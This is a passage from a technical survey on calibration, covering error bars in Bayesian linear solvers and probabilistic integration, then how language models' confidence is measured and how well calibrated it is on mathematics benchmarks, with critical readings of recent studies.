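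We can see the effect in the earlier system, $2x_1 + x_2 = 3$ and $x_1 + 3x_2 = 4$. If the solver starts from zero, its first direction is $b = (3, 4)$, so it multiplies the equations by 3 and 4 and adds them, which gives $10x_1 + 15x_2 = 25$. The usual prior for BayesCG has covariance $A^{-1}$, because this makes the posterior mean equal to the ordinary conjugate gradient estimate. Here the estimate is (0.83, 1.11), with standard deviations of 0.71 and 0.47. The solution is (1, 1), so the errors are only about a quarter of the standard deviations.

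This isn't just luck. If the direction were fixed in advance, the squared error, measured in units of the posterior variance, would average 1 over solutions drawn from the prior. With the direction that BayesCG uses, the average for a system of two equations is

$$\left(\frac{\lambda_1-\lambda_2}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}\right)^2 = 0.2,$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the eigenvalues of $A$, the factors by which it stretches its two principal directions. The error bars are more than twice as wide as they should be, even on the prior's own problems.

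The mismatch can be much larger in big systems. With $d$ unknowns, the expected squared error under the posterior, in the prior's natural units, falls from $d$ to $d-m$ after $m$ steps. For 1,000 unknowns, 50 steps reduce it by only 5%, although conjugate gradients may have almost found the solution by then. *Affine Tracing* describes this as a central difficulty for Bayesian solvers: search directions that give fast convergence tend to give poor calibration, because the solver applies Bayes' rule incorrectly.

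One repair runs extra steps and uses the size of their corrections to set the width of the posterior. In the example, the second step changes the estimate by (0.17, −0.11) and reaches the exact solution, so the standard deviations become 0.17 and 0.11. These are the right size, but the truth always lies exactly one standard deviation from the estimate, so an interval of ±0.9 standard deviations would never contain it and one of ±1.1 always would. *Randomised Postiterations for Calibrated BayesCG* (Vyas, Hegde and Cockayne, 2025) proves that this posterior is never calibrated. According to *Statistical Properties of the Probabilistic Numeric Linear Solver BayesCG* (2022), the usual definition of calibration does not apply to it, because that definition requires a spread that does not depend on $b$.

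Vyas and colleagues instead add random noise to the estimate during the extra steps. In the example, their method returns

$$(1,\,1) + z\,(0.17,\,-0.11),$$

where $z$ is a standard normal random number, and it reports the same standard deviations as before. The truth then lies within one standard deviation in 68% of runs, as it should. But the method achieves this by adding noise to an answer that the extra steps had already made exact. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that one could simply use the better estimate without an error bar. They reply that some applications benefit more from a calibrated solver than from a more accurate one, particularly when later calculations use the error bar.

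The proof also assumes that the extra steps cover every remaining direction. In practice the solver takes only a few extra steps, so the posterior contains no uncertainty about directions the solver has not reached.

Probabilistic iterative methods avoid the problem by applying a classical iteration to the whole distribution. For example, each step can replace every possible solution $x$ with $x + \epsilon(b - Ax)$, where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. This leaves the true solution fixed and multiplies every other point's difference from it by the same matrix, $I - \epsilon A$. The error and the error bar therefore change together, so a distribution that starts calibrated stays calibrated. However, simple iterations like this one usually need many more steps than conjugate gradients.

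### Counting unfinished computation

Fitting a Gaussian process to $n$ data points means solving a linear system with $n$ unknowns, and for large $n$ people often stop the solver early. In 2022 Jonathan Wenger and colleagues proposed computation-aware Gaussian processes, which add the uncertainty from stopping early to the uncertainty from limited data.

Let $A$ be the covariance table of the data, $k$ the list of covariances between the data and a new point, and $k_{**}$ the prior variance there. If $S$ holds the directions explored so far, BayesCG with the prior covariance $A^{-1}$ has posterior covariance $\Sigma = A^{-1} - S(S^\top A S)^{-1}S^\top$. The total variance is then

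$$\underbrace{k_{**} - k^\top A^{-1}k}_{\text{limited data}} + \underbrace{k^\top \Sigma\, k}_{\text{unfinished computation}} = k_{**} - k^\top S(S^\top A S)^{-1}S^\top k.$$

The inverse of $A$, which would take too long to compute, cancels out. The total variance is never smaller than that of the exact Gaussian process, and it falls to that value as the solver finishes. But the combined error bar is only as trustworthy as the solver's. Vyas and colleagues report that Disha Hegde and others showed in 2025 that when a solver is calibrated, its guarantee also holds for the predictions.

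### Are classical error bounds enough?

Numerical analysts already have error bounds, and for the integral of $e^x$ the classical bound was 0.0142, much tighter than the Brownian error bar of 0.064. The usual reply is that such bounds describe the worst case and often cannot be evaluated, since they depend on quantities like the integrand's largest second derivative.

Karvonen and colleagues show that the two approaches are closely related. Let $V$ be the posterior variance of the integral when $\sigma = 1$. Then $\sqrt V$ is also the largest error the method can make on any function of size at most 1, where a norm that depends on the prior measures size. Writing $\lVert f\rVert$ for the size of the function and $\lVert m\rVert$ for that of the posterior mean curve, we have

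$$\text{error} \le \lVert f\rVert\sqrt V, \qquad \text{fitted error bar} = \frac{\lVert m\rVert}{\sqrt N}\sqrt V.$$

To get the fitted error bar, we take the worst-case bound, replace the unknown function $f$ with the known curve $m$, and divide by $\sqrt N$. For the Brownian prior, a function's squared size is the integral of its squared slope. With four steps, the worst-case bound for $e^x$ is 0.129, and the fitted error bar is almost exactly half of that. We can always calculate the fitted error bar, but the true error is no longer guaranteed to fall within it.

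Another classical option is to estimate the error by comparing two approximations. The trapezoid rule gives 1.7539 with two steps and 1.7272 with four. Halving the step should divide the error by about four, so the remaining error should be a third of the difference, or 0.0089, which matches the actual error to four decimal places. This check uses the same five function values and almost no extra work, but it too fails for $\sin^2(4\pi x)$.

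Classical differential equation solvers do not offer guarantees either. Cockayne and colleagues note that the error can exceed the tolerance the user sets. People trust these solvers because the solvers have worked on many typical problems, which is an informal kind of calibration.

The objection is convincing for a single smooth integral that is quick to evaluate, but probabilistic error bars are more useful when each evaluation is expensive or when later decisions depend on several uncertain results. Briol and colleagues compared 56 statistical models by estimating an integral for each. When they ignored numerical error, the top-ranked model sometimes changed with the random numbers used. Their error distributions showed that two models were too close to separate, and that most of the uncertainty came from one of the two integration steps.

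*Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (Smyl, 2025) describes a way to get an error distribution without choosing a prior over functions. The method is to run an accurate simulation and a faster, cruder one on the same training problems, then use the mean and covariance of the differences to describe the fast simulation's error on new problems. Medical imaging researchers have used this to correct for coarse grids. But a normal distribution with that mean and covariance can have the wrong shape, as it did for the errors in a simulation of a deformed steel plate. The method also requires many accurate runs, and its error bars are reliable only for problems like those in the training set.

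## Where does a language model's confidence come from?

Researchers have several ways to get a probability out of a language model. None of these probabilities comes from a prior over answers that someone chose, as the error bar of a numerical algorithm does. They refer to different events, so they can differ for the same answer even when each is accurate.

In an example from *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, correctly answers 897 to the question "What is 952 − 55?" The table compares five ways of getting a probability for this answer from the model.

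| Method | Event, for the answer 897 | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The model writes exactly "897" | None, but requires access to the model's probabilities |
| Probability of "true" | 897 is correct | One short run, with the same access |
| Stated confidence | Whatever the request names, usually that 897 is correct | A few more words |
| Sampling agreement | Another run would also give 897 | A full run for each sample |
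| Trained classifier | Whatever its training examples recorded | Access to the network's internal values, and many marked answers |

### What each number measures

Tokens are the fragments of text that a model writes one at a time. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in "897" gives the probability that the model writes that exact text. But the model could also have written "It's 897" or "The answer is 897", so the probability is split among these versions. It is split further when a question has many right answers. Lin and colleagues also asked for any prime number below 208. There are 46, so a model that always named a prime and chose evenly among them would always be right, yet it would give each answer a probability of only about 2%.

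We can avoid this problem by showing the model its answer (say, 952 − 55 = 897), asking whether it is true or false, and reading off the probability of the token for "true". This probability is about whether the answer is correct, but it can depend on irrelevant details, such as who wrote the answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it.

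Stated confidence works with any model that writes text, including the many whose owners do not reveal token probabilities. But the model produces the digits of "61%" the same way it produces any other text, so nothing guarantees that 61% of the answers given that confidence are correct.

Suppose we ask the question in ten separate runs and get 897 eight times, 907 once and 887 once. The sampling agreement on 897 is 80%. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that agreement is "not a correctness probability", although the two tend to rise together. A model that always forgot to subtract the borrowed ten would answer 907 in every run, and its agreement would be 100%. High agreement on a wrong answer is common on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.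 When at least 80% of runs agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

If the model replies with a bare number, sampling agreement simply estimates the token probability. The two differ when the model writes out some working $z$ before its answer $\hat y$ to the question $x$:

$$P(\hat y \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(\hat y \mid x, z).$$

Sampling agreement estimates the left-hand side, which averages over all the ways the working might go. The token probability of the final answer is only the last factor, for one piece of working. Once the working has reached "so 952 − 55 = 907", the model is almost certain to answer 907, so the high token probability is weak evidence that the working is right.

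The last method uses activations, the values that the network computes as it processes text. Researchers collect questions on which they know whether the model succeeded, and fit a simple formula to the activations. The usual choice is a linear probe,

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b),$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are the fitted numbers, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The probe takes almost no computation once trained. But its probabilities reflect the frequencies in its training questions, and they may be wrong for questions of another kind.

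### The 2022 studies

Lin and colleagues were the first to show a model stating calibrated confidence in its own answers. They trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 additions and subtractions, each paired with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence to state. They sorted the questions into types, for example by number of digits, and set the confidence for each type to the share that GPT-3 got right. A stated 61% for "952 − 55 = 897" would mean that GPT-3 gets about 61% of similar subtractions right. The researchers chose the reference class themselves and acknowledged that it was sometimes too broad. For example, "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low confidence because GPT-3 did poorly on most two-digit multiplications.

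They then tested the methods on new kinds of arithmetic, without changing GPT-3's answers. The table gives the Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Method | Questions with several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, after training | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Probability of "true", after training | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| Token probability | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| The same probability for every question | 0.341 | 0.153 |

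Stated confidence was clearly best on questions with several right answers, where token probabilities make little sense. It was still too low on those questions, because GPT-3 typically got 65% of them right and only 21% of the ones it had trained on. On multiplication and division, stated confidence did no better than giving every question the same probability. GPT-3 had learned something about its own accuracy, but its calibration only partly carried over to new questions.

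Later that year, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, asked models with up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) whether their own answers to trivia, arithmetic and programming questions were true. Without examples, the models usually gave "true" a probability near 50%, and these probabilities were poorly calibrated. The probabilities improved when the prompt included twenty solved examples, and again when the model saw five of its own attempts before judging one of them, although seeing the attempts helped less with long answers. For the subtraction, the model might see 897, 897, 907, 897 and 887, and then judge 897. These attempts give the model some of the information that sampling agreement uses.

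Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict their probability of success from the question alone, measured as the share of 30 attempts that would be correct. After training only on trivia, the largest model's predictions separated the arithmetic questions it would get right from those it would get wrong with an AUROC of 0.93, but their Brier score was 0.194. Adding arithmetic and other tasks to the training cut the Brier score to 0.042. Discrimination transferred from trivia to arithmetic much better than calibration did.

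### Why predicting text can produce calibrated answers

Kadavath and colleagues found that large base models, which are language models trained only to predict text, were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why this calibration should extend to free-text answers, which can be worded in many ways.

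The theory groups replies by meaning, so "897" and "It's 897" belong to one group. The model's confidence is the total probability of its most likely group, and agreement among sampled replies estimates this probability. Training minimises the log loss, which is $-\ln p$ when the model gives probability $p$ to the text that actually follows.

Suppose that on many questions a model gives its top group a probability of 0.7, but that group is right only 60% of the time. The part of the loss that depends on this probability is, on average,

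$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696.$$

If the model scaled down every reply in the top group so that their total became 0.6, and scaled up the rest to match, this would fall to

$$-0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4 \approx 0.673.$$

A miscalibrated model can therefore always reduce its loss by applying a rule that depends only on its confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues prove this and the converse, that no such rule can reduce the loss of a perfectly calibrated model. The argument resembles the one for logical inductors, in which a lasting fault in the prices would let some trader profit.

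Training has to find the improvement, though, and Nakkiran and colleagues assume that it finds those that are easy to learn. Because the model writes one token at a time, it has to start adjusting with the first. For each possible next token, let $g$ be the chance that a reply continuing with that token ends up in the top group. To multiply the weight of the whole group by $r$, the model must multiply the token's probability by

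$$1 - g + rg$$

and then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. Going from 0.7 to 0.6 requires $r \approx 0.64$. To choose $r$, the model needs some internal measure of how its answers will be distributed before it has written anything. It does not need to know which answer is correct.

The theory therefore predicts calibration for base models that answer at once, on questions similar to their training text. It gives no reason to expect calibration in three other cases:

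- after training that rewards good replies instead of minimising prediction loss;
- when the model writes out its working, since it usually cannot tell where the working will lead;
- on unusual questions, such as tests built around popular misconceptions.

Only the link between calibration and loss has a full proof. For the other steps, Nakkiran and colleagues prove weaker claims and rely on experiments.

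The researchers ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, drawing 50 replies to each trivia or mathematics question. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, and the small ones did about as well as the large ones. Even on mathematics problems, the models' probabilities roughly matched how often their answers were correct. Answering these problems directly involves logical uncertainty, because the model has to guess the result of a calculation it has not written out.

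Many models with further training were overconfident. In one comparison of three versions of the same model, the base version and a version trained to imitate good replies were better calibrated than a version trained to favour the preferred reply in each of many pairs. Imitation training minimises prediction loss, as base training does, so this result fits the theory that calibration depends on the type of loss and not on further training as such.

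Written-out working also broke the calibration on mathematics, but it made base models underconfident. Suppose a model that shows its working reaches the correct answer, 897, in 60% of runs, and its wrong answers are scattered over many numbers. Then 897 wins the vote almost every time, so the winning answer is nearly always right even though only 60% of runs agree on it. Models with further training were underconfident in this way on school word problems but overconfident on competition-style problems. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that reasoning makes wrong runs more likely to settle on the same answer, which is one way agreement can lead to overconfidence.

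In a more direct test, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to predict a base model's distribution of answers from the question alone. The models were well calibrated where the add-ons succeeded. When the models wrote out their working, the add-ons did worst and calibration was poor. All these results concern agreement among sampled answers, and the theory leaves open whether stated confidence should be calibrated.

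### Confidence before and after the working

The event a probability describes also depends on when we ask for it. In one prompt, *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asks a model how likely it is to solve a problem and instructs it not to solve it. In another, the paper shows the model its answer and asks how likely that answer is to be correct. The first prompt asks for a success probability, written $P(c=1 \mid x)$ in the notation of Finlay and colleagues, and the second for an answer probability, $P(c=1 \mid x, z, \hat y)$.

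In our ten runs, eight gave the right answer, so 80% is a good probability beforehand. Afterwards, we can check each answer by adding 55, which should give 952. The eight answers of 897 pass, so their probability rises to 1, and the other two fail, so theirs falls to 0. Both the 80% and the later probabilities are reasonable given the information available at the time. Stating 80% for every run gives a Brier score of 0.16, and using the probabilities from after the check gives a score of 0.

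The two probabilities must still agree on average:

$$P(c=1 \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[P(c=1 \mid x, z, \hat y) \mid x\bigr],$$

where the average is over the working and answers that the model might produce. If a model's confidence usually rises after it has worked on a certain kind of question, either the earlier figure was too low or the later one is too high. Christiano and colleagues asked the same of heuristic estimators when they required that nobody be able to predict the direction of the next revision.

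A model's stated confidence is usually more informative after it has worked on the problem. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared the confidence that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated before and after answering. On mathematics, their average AUROC rose from 0.61 before answering to 0.77 afterwards. Kale set the models to choose the most likely token at every step, which removes the deliberate randomness from their replies. The question and the network then already determine whether a model will succeed, so even the probability it states before answering expresses logical uncertainty about the output of its own computation.

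Linear probes can pick up some of this information before the model writes anything. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions. The probes predicted success on other factual questions better than the models' stated forecasts did. Long reasoning makes prediction harder. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe predicted whether the majority answer from five runs of a reasoning model would be right with an AUROC of 0.64, and a more flexible classifier reached 0.76.

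### Does a model have to explore the alternatives first?

A language model's stated confidence might reflect information already present inside the network, or the model might have to write out alternatives before it can give a useful number. Podolak and Verma (2025) tested these explanations in *Read Your Own Mind*, using a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek and 270 questions, about half of them mathematical. They controlled how much the model wrote before answering, adding the word "Wait" to make it continue whenever it was about to stop early.

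When the model did no reasoning, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, close to chance. A few hundred tokens of reasoning raised this to 0.80. Better answers can't explain all of the gain, because on factual questions 200 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 while accuracy hardly changed. The model remained overconfident, with an average confidence of about 95% when it was right and about 80% when it was wrong.

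Podolak and Verma also drew ten short answers to each question and measured their spread. This took about as much text as 200 tokens of reasoning and had a higher AUROC over all the questions (0.88 against 0.72). But the two AUROCs are hard to compare exactly because the methods were sorting different sets of answers. Only 37% of the most common short answers were correct, compared with 55% of the answers after reasoning.

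Finally, Podolak and Verma gave the reasoning to a different model and asked it to predict which answer DeepSeek's model would choose. The second model's uncertainty predicted errors almost as well as the DeepSeek model's stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.84 against 0.85. They conclude that the DeepSeek model has no hidden confidence estimate to report and must create one by exploring.

The experiments support the value of exploring, but not the full conclusion. A reader can recover the information from the text even if the network also holds it internally. The instructions told the model to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned, which may account for some of the improvement. There is also direct evidence of an internal signal. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Gemma 3 on trivia questions without written reasoning,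 where its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71. They copied the activations at the line break just after a low-confidence answer to the same position after a high-confidence answer to another question. The stated confidence fell, although that question and answer had not changed. The network computes these activations before it reaches the request for a confidence, so it cannot be working out its confidence only when asked.

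However, this internal signal may reflect a model's commitment to its answer more than the answer's correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and state their confidence. Later he showed them their answers and let them commit to each one or replace it with "I don't know". In four models without written reasoning, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities. Stated confidence was usually much better at predicting which answers the model would keep. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern. A stated 61% for "897" may therefore be a better guide to whether the model would withdraw the answer than to whether 952 − 55 is 897.

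## How well calibrated are models on mathematics questions with known answers?

Researchers can use mathematics questions with known answers to test directly whether the answers a model gives a 61% probability are correct about 61% of the time. They usually take the questions from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing models.

One such set comes from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) gave eight models the 60 problems from 2024 and 2025, five times each, and asked for a confidence with every answer. They also tested the models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. For SimpleQA, they measured calibration only on the questions a model attempted. The table shows five of the models. Qwen2.5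 and DeepSeek-V3 are ordinary chat models, and the other three are reasoning models.

| Model | AIME accuracy | AIME ECE | AIME AUROC | SimpleQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 10% | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 66% | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Skywork-32B | 51% | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 0.14 | 0.94 | 0.32 |

The reasoning models had much lower calibration error on AIME, but much of the improvement came from getting more answers right. ECE is at least the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, because overconfidence in one group of answers doesn't cancel out underconfidence in another. Mean confidence was therefore at most 80% for DeepSeek-V3 and 82% for R1. If both models were overconfident throughout, as seems likely, their mean confidence was about the same, but R1 was right three times as often.

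Differences in accuracy do not fully explain the differences in calibration. Skywork is R1-Distill-Qwen with further training on mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers. It got fewer AIME problems right than R1-Distill-Qwen but was better calibrated. The AUROC also rose in every reasoning model, which cannot happen just because more answers are correct. On SimpleQA, where reasoning helps less, R1 was better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3, but the two smaller reasoning models were no better calibrated than Qwen2.5.

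Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with chat versions of the same models on six sets of questions. The models chose one of ten confidence ranges, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC. (The published tables contain identical figures for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, so some of these comparisons may be wrong.)

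Yoon and colleagues split two question sets into mathematics and other subjects. On both sets, every model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better in mathematics. R1-Distill-Qwen, for example, had an AUROC of 0.84 on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, and 0.65 on the rest. But the format may exaggerate the difference, because a model can detect a mistake when the number it calculates is not among the options. Yoon and colleagues saw chat models pick the nearest option in such cases and lower their confidence from 95% to 85%. However, R1 still reached an AUROC of 0.94 on AIME, which has no answer options.

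The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though their developers have since released stronger ones. *Beyond Calibration* tested both on 500 questions from Mathematics Stack Exchange. When confidence was measured after answering, GPT-5.4 had an ECE of 0.32 on these questions and 0.19 on trivia, while Claude had 0.11 and 0.08. The test limited replies to 450 tokens, which left little room for reasoning.

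### Token probabilities

*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of calculating confidence from the token probabilities of five open models. The test questions were arithmetic word problems, including GSM8K (grade-school problems) and GSMHard (the same problems with larger numbers). The table gives the ECE of four methods for two of the models.

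| Model and questions | Accuracy | Answer tokens | All tokens | Probability of "true" | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 82.4% | 0.166 | 0.053 | 0.097 | 0.149 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 35.0% | 0.622 | 0.457 | 0.333 | 0.152 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 95.8% | 0.042 | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSMHard | 81.0% | 0.190 | 0.144 | 0.183 | 0.028 |

The first method averages the probabilities of the tokens in the final answer. For Qwen3, the resulting expected calibration error (ECE) equals the share of wrong answers, 4.2% on GSM8K and 19.0% on GSMHard, so the model must have given nearly every answer a probability close to 1. We would expect this if the written working already determines the answer.

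Averaging the token probabilities over the whole response, including the working, gave a lower ECE for every model and question set. Ma and colleagues found that this average tends to rise during a correct response and fall during a wrong one. But the average token probability need not equal the chance of being correct. Llama's average was between 0.77 and 0.88 on GSM8K and no higher than 0.81 on GSMHard. Its good calibration on GSM8K may therefore be partly a coincidence, because Llama happened to get 82% of those problems right.

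Dropout switches off random parts of the network while it processes a finished response. Confidence is lower when the probabilities of the answer tokens change more. This method did best on GSMHard for all five models, but Ma and colleagues chose the dropout rate separately for each model and question set, which gave the method an advantage.

*On Calibration of Modern Language Models*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports the same main findings. Its abstract is so similar that it probably describes the same study, and we shouldn't count it as independent confirmation.

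### Too confident on hard questions, not confident enough on easy ones

Llama's accuracy was 47 percentage points lower on GSMHard than on GSM8K, but its confidence did not fall to match. Psychologists have known about this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. People become more overconfident as questions get harder, and they can be underconfident on easy ones. Nakkiran and colleagues' results for sampling agreement on school and competition problems also fit this pattern.

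Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models for the effect after publishing their analysis plan. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school entrance test, where accuracy was 59%, and underconfident on easy science and reading questions.

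None of the question sets was mathematical, but one, LifeEval, has answers that a program can calculate. The model guesses the age at which a person will die, given their sex and current age, and states the probability that the guess is within a certain number of years. Official life tables then give the true probability. For a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% on average and the true figure was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5% and the true figure was 92.0%. A straight line through these two points is

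$$\text{confidence} \approx 0.29 + 0.56 \times \text{true probability}.$$

Confidence changed only about half as much as it should have. On this line, the models are overconfident when the true probability is below 66% and underconfident above that. The effect was much weaker in reasoning models, whose overconfidence grew by 1.7 percentage points when the best achievable success rate fell by 10 points, compared with 7.3 points in chat models.

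A hard-easy effect doesn't require a general bias towards confidence, since even a calibrated forecaster who always says 50% shows it. Michael and colleagues argue that the effect arises because confidence is a noisy measure of accuracy and so varies too little with difficulty. In LifeEval, however, the difficulty is obvious from the question, since a margin of one year is clearly harder than a margin of 20.

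In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, a 2026 study from Princeton, Mei, Zhang and colleagues tested four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 on five benchmarks. They did not report separate results for mathematics. Expected calibration error was higher on the benchmarks where accuracy was lower. The correlation between calibration error and accuracy was −0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, close to −1 for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. A model whose confidence followed its accuracy would have a correlation near zero.

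The effect also makes it hard to correct a model's confidence using a different set of questions. Ma and colleagues fitted a rule that replaces each level of confidence with the accuracy observed at that level. Fitted on GSMHard problems, the rule cut the ECE of Llama's answer tokens on that set from 0.62 to 0.06. Fitting it on GSM8K instead lowered the ECE on GSMHard by only 0.21, and fitting it on GSMHard raised the ECE on GSM8K by 0.19. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) reports a similar failure for a confidence score learned on GSM8K. On harder problems from another benchmark, MATH, the score had a mean squared error of 0.30 for a Llama model, worse than the 0.25 from assigning 50% to every answer.

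### Does longer reasoning cause overconfidence?

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose that a model commits to an answer early and then writes text that supports it, so its confidence rises even when the answer is wrong. They tested this on 47 trick questions, mostly short puzzles in mathematics and logic. In one, a frog at the bottom of a 10-metre wall climbs 3 metres each day and slips back 2 metres each night. It reaches the top on day 8, but a common wrong answer is day 10.

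The amount of reasoning was varied only for Llama-3.1-8B, by changing the instructions. Mean confidence in the table is the sum of the reported accuracy and gap.

| Reasoning | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.954 | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Two or three sentences | 0.732 | 0.981 | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Step by step | 0.653 | 0.989 | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Several approaches, with checks | 0.739 | 0.984 | 0.245 | 0.015 |

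The reported ECE values must be wrong, because ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. That gap supports a different conclusion from the one in the paper's title. Llama was almost certain of its answers at every reasoning level, and its overconfidence halved at the highest level because more of its answers were correct. Even this result is uncertain, because only 42% of replies contained a usable answer and confidence.

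The evidence that reasoning harms calibration is better for questions that reasoning cannot settle. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on how confident experts were in statements about the climate. The model's overconfidence rose from 6% without reasoning to 21.3% with up to 384 reasoning tokens. The answer depends on what a panel of experts wrote, and a model that hasn't memorized it cannot work it out by reasoning.

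When Mei and colleagues increased the amount of reasoning in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, both accuracy and calibration improved on average, although their abstract states that reasoning models become "even more overconfident with deeper reasoning". On GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% and ECE fell by 5.5%. Calibration got worse on SimpleQA, where more reasoning hardly improved accuracy.

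On questions that the models got wrong at every level of reasoning, ECE equals the mean confidence, which rose with more reasoning by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. This result is compatible with perfect calibration. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right with little reasoning and 80% with more, and states those figures as its confidence on every question. It is calibrated both times, but its confidence on the questions it always gets wrong rises from 60% to 80%. The increase shows only that the model's confidence does not distinguish those questions from the rest.

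Yoon and colleagues measured models' confidence by stopping their reasoning at successive points and asking for an answer. As the reasoning progressed, the calibration of reasoning models steadily improved, while that of chat models showed no clear trend. Removing passages in which a model explored alternatives or went back on a step made its calibration worse. Similarly, Podolak and Verma found that a few hundred tokens of reasoning greatly improved the AUROC.

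*Beyond Calibration* found that the benefit of stating confidence after answering, instead of before, varies with the model and the subject. On mathematics, ECE fell from 0.38 before answering to 0.32 afterwards for GPT-5.4, and from 0.19 to 0.11 for Claude. On logic puzzles, it fell from 0.48 to 0.29 for GPT-5.4 but rose from 0.34 to 0.47 for Claude, whose AUROC also fell. Nobody has explained why the two models differ.

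Zeng and colleagues found that models wrote longer reasoning and stated lower confidence when they were less accurate. Hard questions probably cause all three, so comparing different questions does not show how longer reasoning on the same question would affect accuracy or confidence.

Most of the conflict can be explained by whether reasoning can find the answer. If it can, as is often true in mathematics, accuracy rises to match confidence that was already high; otherwise, confidence may rise without a gain in accuracy. The claim that longer reasoning generally makes models overconfident is therefore too broad, and the evidence for it in mathematics is weak.

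### Typing errors, rewording and irrelevant detail

Rewording a problem without changing its meaning can make a model more likely to get it wrong. A calibrated model should then become less confident.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (*DisCal*, ACL 2026) added typing errors to 30% of the words in GSM8K problems but left the numbers unchanged. The accuracy of DeepSeek-7B, a small reasoning model, fell from 85.7% to 59.1%, and the expected calibration error of its answer tokens rose from 0.097 to 0.358. These figures are consistent with a mean confidence of about 95% both with and without the errors.

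On the same misspelled problems, agreement among five runs was a better measure of confidence than token probabilities, with an ECE of 0.14 compared with 0.36 and an AUROC of 0.81 compared with 0.58. In one problem containing "numbre" and "htan", three runs gave the correct answer of 25% and two gave 100%, but the token probability of the first run's answer was 0.9995. Zhang and colleagues combined the two kinds of signal in a formula with three fitted weights, which reduced the ECE on GSM8K to 0.05. They fitted the weights on problems with the same kind of errors, so the improvement may not extend to other mistakes that real users make.

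*MSCR* (Sun et al.) found that replacing single words with close equivalents also reduced accuracy, by up to 50% on GSM8K and 35% on a set of harder problems, and made replies much longer. Open models also performed worse on *GSM-Noise* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues), a set of grade-school problems with the kinds of clutter that real users add. Neither result shows whether confidence fell along with accuracy. *CaliDist* (2026) proposes adjusting a model's confidence according to how the model behaves when distracting text is added.

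Some changes to the prompt matter much less. *Beyond Calibration* translated its questions into Marathi, an Indian language, and the ECE on mathematics changed by no more than 0.03 for either model. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) used factual questions and reworded only the request for a confidence. The stated confidences had an average correlation of 0.91 with the original ones.

### Memorised answers

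Language models learn from web text, which includes many benchmark questions and their answers. If a model has memorised an answer, its high confidence is justified for that question, but we can learn little from it about the model's calibration on new questions.

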